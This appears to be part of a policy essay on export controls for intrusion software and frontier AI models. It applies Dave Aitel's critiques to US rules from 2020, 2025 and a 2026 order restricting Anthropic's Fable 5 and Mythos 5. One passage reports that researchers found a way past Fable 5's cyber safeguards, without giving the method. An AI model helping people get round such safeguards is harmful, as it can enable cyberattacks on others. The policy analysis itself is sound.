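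Moussouris warned in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that licensing could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. WannaCry struck in May 2017, after the 2013 text had applied in the European Union for more than two years. She gave no example of a response the controls had delayed. Responders may have had exemptions or ignored the rules, but the case suggests governments did not enforce the text as broadly as its critics read it.

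The wording remained unclear after the revision. SIPRI's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) reports that companies still do not know how the controls treat exploits written to test a client's defenses when no vulnerability disclosure follows. One government official told Bromley and Brockmann that the controls cover exploits themselves unless they are part of vulnerability disclosure, whereas BIS had said that its draft did not cover exploits themselves. A company that sells exploits said that direct contact with its licensing authority had resolved its questions. Such contact is easier for an established exporter than for a lone researcher.

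License statistics do not show how much research the controls have delayed. The European Union has published figures for 2022 and 2023, but only 14 of its member states supplied data. They list applications, approvals and refusals by type of item, but not whether the applicant was a security company or a spyware vendor.

### Evidence on spyware

The controls at first worked poorly against the companies they were meant for. Anderson had found that the entries matched Hacking Team's products, yet Italy gave the company a blanket license to export worldwide, as a Symantec executive told Congress in testimony quoted by Maurer. Documents leaked in July 2015 showed that Hacking Team's customers included security agencies in more than 20 countries, among them Sudan. The Italian government had the power to examine each sale and gave it up, so better wording would not have prevented this. The case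 supports Aitel's point that Wassenaar controls are unilateral in practice.

Governments have refused some exports. Bromley and Brockmann cite two 2018 Swiss court judgments on refused licenses, one for software bound for Turkey and one for telecommunications goods bound for China. A British official told them that the United Kingdom had used its catch-all powers, which it widened in 2022, to control exports of surveillance technology. The European Union created a catch-all for unlisted surveillance items in 2021, but Bromley and Brockmann found no report of any member state using it.

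Nobody has reliable figures for the spyware trade before and after 2013, so the controls may have prevented sales that never became public. They did not end the abuse of spyware, since Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that the Serbian authorities were using it against journalists and activists. In 2024, France and Britain, which had proposed the 2013 controls, started the Pall Mall Process, an initiative on commercial hacking tools. The 27 states that have endorsed its voluntary code of practice promise to use export controls, but the code treats them as one of several measures, including sanctions and standards for governments that buy the tools.

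Controls on goods and software that cross a border are also hard to apply to some of the trade. A hacker for hire can break into a target's phone and send the customer only the results. A spyware company can keep its program on a remote server and sell access to it. Bromley and Brockmann found that states disagree on whether using software this way, without downloading it, counts as an export.

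## How far does the argument carry over to AI models?

Aitel extended his critique to machine learning in a 2020 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He was writing about a narrow rule on image-analysis software, before the US government had tried to control AI models themselves. The government has since tried twice, with a rule in January 2025 and an order to the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. Aitel does not appear to have commented publicly on either, so the conclusions drawn here from applying his tests to them may not be his own.

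### What Aitel has written about AI

On 6 January 2020 BIS began to require a license to export certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) explained that such software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The rule applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyze pictures and three-dimensional scans of the earth's surface. A product needed a license only if it did all of the following:

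- gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples with and without the object of interest;
- made the examples of the object more uniform in scale, color and rotation;
- trained the network on both sets of examples;
- found the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

Aitel, in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, objected that the first three criteria describe almost any work of this kind, and that only the last was special. But the rule was narrower and easier to avoid than this objection suggests, because software had to meet all four criteria. The last one kept the rule from covering machine learning in general. The other three narrowed it further, since a developer could apparently have escaped the rule by leaving out the graphical interface.

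His other argument fits the rule better. The same code could analyze medical scans or video game images without a license. He concluded that, in general, the more widely useful a technology is, the less a control on any one use achieves. He contrasted the rule, which contained no numbers, with a chip control that allows exports at 15 nanometers and forbids them at 7. He also doubted that the rule could work when public projects already did much the same thing.

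The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put the software in a temporary category, where controls last one year. BIS could extend the control twice if the United States had asked Wassenaar to adopt it too. The United States did ask, but the pandemic stopped the members from meeting formally in 2020 and cut short their discussions in 2021. The second extension ran to 6 January 2023, according to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). After that date the software would drop off the list unless BIS reclassified it or renewed the control, and it is unclear whether BIS did either.

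Aitel does not oppose all regulation of AI. In *AI and Secure Code Generation* (2025), he and Dan Geer, a veteran security researcher, called for risk-based rules on AI-written code, with stricter oversight of high-impact systems. They also wanted continuous monitoring in place of periodic audits, and records of the models, prompts and data behind a piece of software. Their proposals concern the safety of AI-written code, not who should be allowed to use a model. In October 2025 Aitel discussed Aardvark, OpenAI's automated tool for finding and patching flaws, on the Security Conversations podcast. The outline of that episode, *OpenAI's Dave Aitel talks Aardvark, economics of bug-hunting with LLMs* (2025), includes the zero-day trade but not export controls on AI.

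### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS issued its first control on AI models on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes an exception for companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, subject to security conditions, and a presumption of denial for license applications involving companies based elsewhere.

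The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. But it covered some models trained abroad, if their developers had used advanced chips subject to US export rules.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law firm Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of non-enforcement, which suggests that the text may have remained in the regulations. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, indicated that the administration also opposed export controls on open-weight models, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports.

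### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named export needs a license without creating a general rule. Anthropic needed a license to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter the first use of export controls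 to restrict access to an AI model.

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that it had refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, and said the law did not require one.

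The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

Within two days, security experts led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos published an open letter asking Commerce to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures. The signatories argued that defenders needed the models and that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, replied that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos 5.

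Katie Moussouris compared the order to the 2013 intrusion software controls, which she had helped renegotiate, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown her the research behind the order, and she judged that it described ordinary defensive work. She thought the government was again harming defenders without impeding attackers.

On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

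### Aitel's tests applied to the three controls

| Test | 2020 imagery rule | 2025 weights rule | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable threshold | None | 10^26 training operations | None; it named two models |
| Foreign availability | Aitel thought similar software was already public | Exempted open models and weaker closed ones | Other models matched the reported finding, but perhaps not the models' full abilities |
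| General usefulness | Covered one use of widely used methods | Covered the weights, whatever their use | Covered every use |
| Cost | Licenses for makers of one kind of product | Licenses and security requirements for holding weights abroad | Loss of both models for all users |
| Way to remove it | Expired unless renewed | Exemption widened as open models improved | Negotiation |

Commerce named two models, so Anthropic knew exactly what was controlled, but other developers could not tell whether their models would be next. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds in the temporary category it used in 2020, which would give the whole industry a common standard and could bring back an expiry date.

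The evidence on foreign availability is mixed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon research. Every model tested could also reproduce the one exploit that Fable 5 had written. This weakens the case for acting on the Amazon research alone. But Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so foreign buyers could not get an equivalent elsewhere. The dispute was about whether the method gave access to those greater abilities. Administration officials told Fox Business that it did, while Anthropic said that it exposed only routine defensive work. Moussouris's reading supports Anthropic on this point, but her claim that the order did nothing to impede attackers goes too far if Mythos 5 was as capable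 as Anthropic believed.

The order covered every use of Fable 5, which avoided the weakness Aitel saw in controls on a single use but also took the model away from people doing unrelated work. The alternative is to leave the model available and block dangerous requests, but Aitel's principle applies there too, since people look for flaws both to repair software and to attack it. Before Commerce lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more of the harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to a weaker model. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this slows routine defensive work.

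### Would a capability threshold meet his objection?

Aitel's preference for numerical thresholds can support some controls on AI models and count against others. Suppose BIS required a license for any model that could exploit more than a stated share of a fixed set of software flaws, without human help and within a stated budget. This control would meet his objection that control-list entries for software lack a measurable threshold, provided two laboratories could run the test and get the same result. A control on models "useful for cyberattacks" would not meet it, because officials would again be judging software by a description of its use.

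The 2025 rule's threshold is easier to check, since developers can count the operations they use in training. But it measures how much computation went into a model instead of what the model can do. A developer with better training methods could build a more dangerous model and stay below the threshold. Any fixed number would also become outdated quickly, as Aitel warned in 2018 about computing.

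Capability is harder to measure. In 2025 Aitel and Geer thought existing tests of how well models find flaws revealed more about the tests' limits than about the models. They also distinguished a flaw in the code from a flaw that an attacker can reach and exploit. A test that only counted the flaws a model found would therefore be a poor measure of danger.

Officials would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. If they tested with safeguards off, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would score about the same, so Anthropic would gain nothing under the rule by making a safer version. If they tested with safeguards on, a newly discovered way around them could push a product over the threshold after millions of people had started using it, which is close to what happened in June 2026.

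Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating such discoveries. Methods would be rated on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could learn them. The first criterion resembles Aitel's test of foreign availability, because a method scores low if widely available models can already do the same thing. The June proposal described only high and low scores, without units or a cutoff for government action, so it did not yet include the kind of number Aitel wanted.

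### How AI models differ from exploit tools

Anyone can copy Metasploit, run it on an ordinary computer and pass it on, so no government could have quickly cut off all its users. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which need large numbers of advanced chips, and most customers use them remotely without having the weights. That is why Anthropic could cut off all its users within hours.

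A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse. Aitel objected in 2018 that controls based on use depend on facts a seller cannot know. This objection is weaker when the seller handles every request. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect misuse, but it still has to guess whether someone looking for a flaw intends to fix it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that such arrangements turn companies into gatekeepers, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

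Remote use also makes export law harder to apply, because the user receives the model's answers but not the model itself. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

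The existing intrusion software entries would probably not cover a general-purpose model either, since it is hard to call such a model "specially designed" to generate exploits. But Rozenshtein notes that a model's answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. An unpublished explanation of how to build an exploit might then need a license whether a researcher or a model wrote it, unless an exception applied. Commerce instead restricted the models as a whole.

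Governments can also prohibit help with particular weapons without defining which AI models are dangerous. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that Americans who use an AI model to help develop a bioweapon already violate US export controls, wherever the model comes from. This approach works better against people who knowingly help than against customers who hide what they are doing.

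Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off users. The open letter's signatories thought Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and Moussouris expected many foreign and open models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. She also wrote that Chinese developers had advanced partly by distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Distillation gives the government a reason to restrict remote access as well as weights. But she said these developers had carried on with other American models during the shutdown, so an order against one company would achieve little.

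Chip controls come closest to Aitel's ideal, because chips have measurable properties and few companies can make the best ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that three years of tightening these controls failed to hold China back. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures partly reflect price and can't show how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with unlimited chips, but they are still a reason to doubt that a clear threshold is enough to make a control effective.

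In 2018 Aitel wanted governments to work out beforehand how long a control would last. A control on a leading AI model may last only months, but that could still be useful if defenders spent the time fixing flaws before attackers got a comparable model. The June order at first took the models away from defenders too. The exemption for trusted partners made better use of the time, as did OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6 first to vetted partners at the government's request. Moussouris objects that most organizations will never qualify for such access. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, wants the government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced cyber abilities, because defenders would otherwise turn to Chinese ones.
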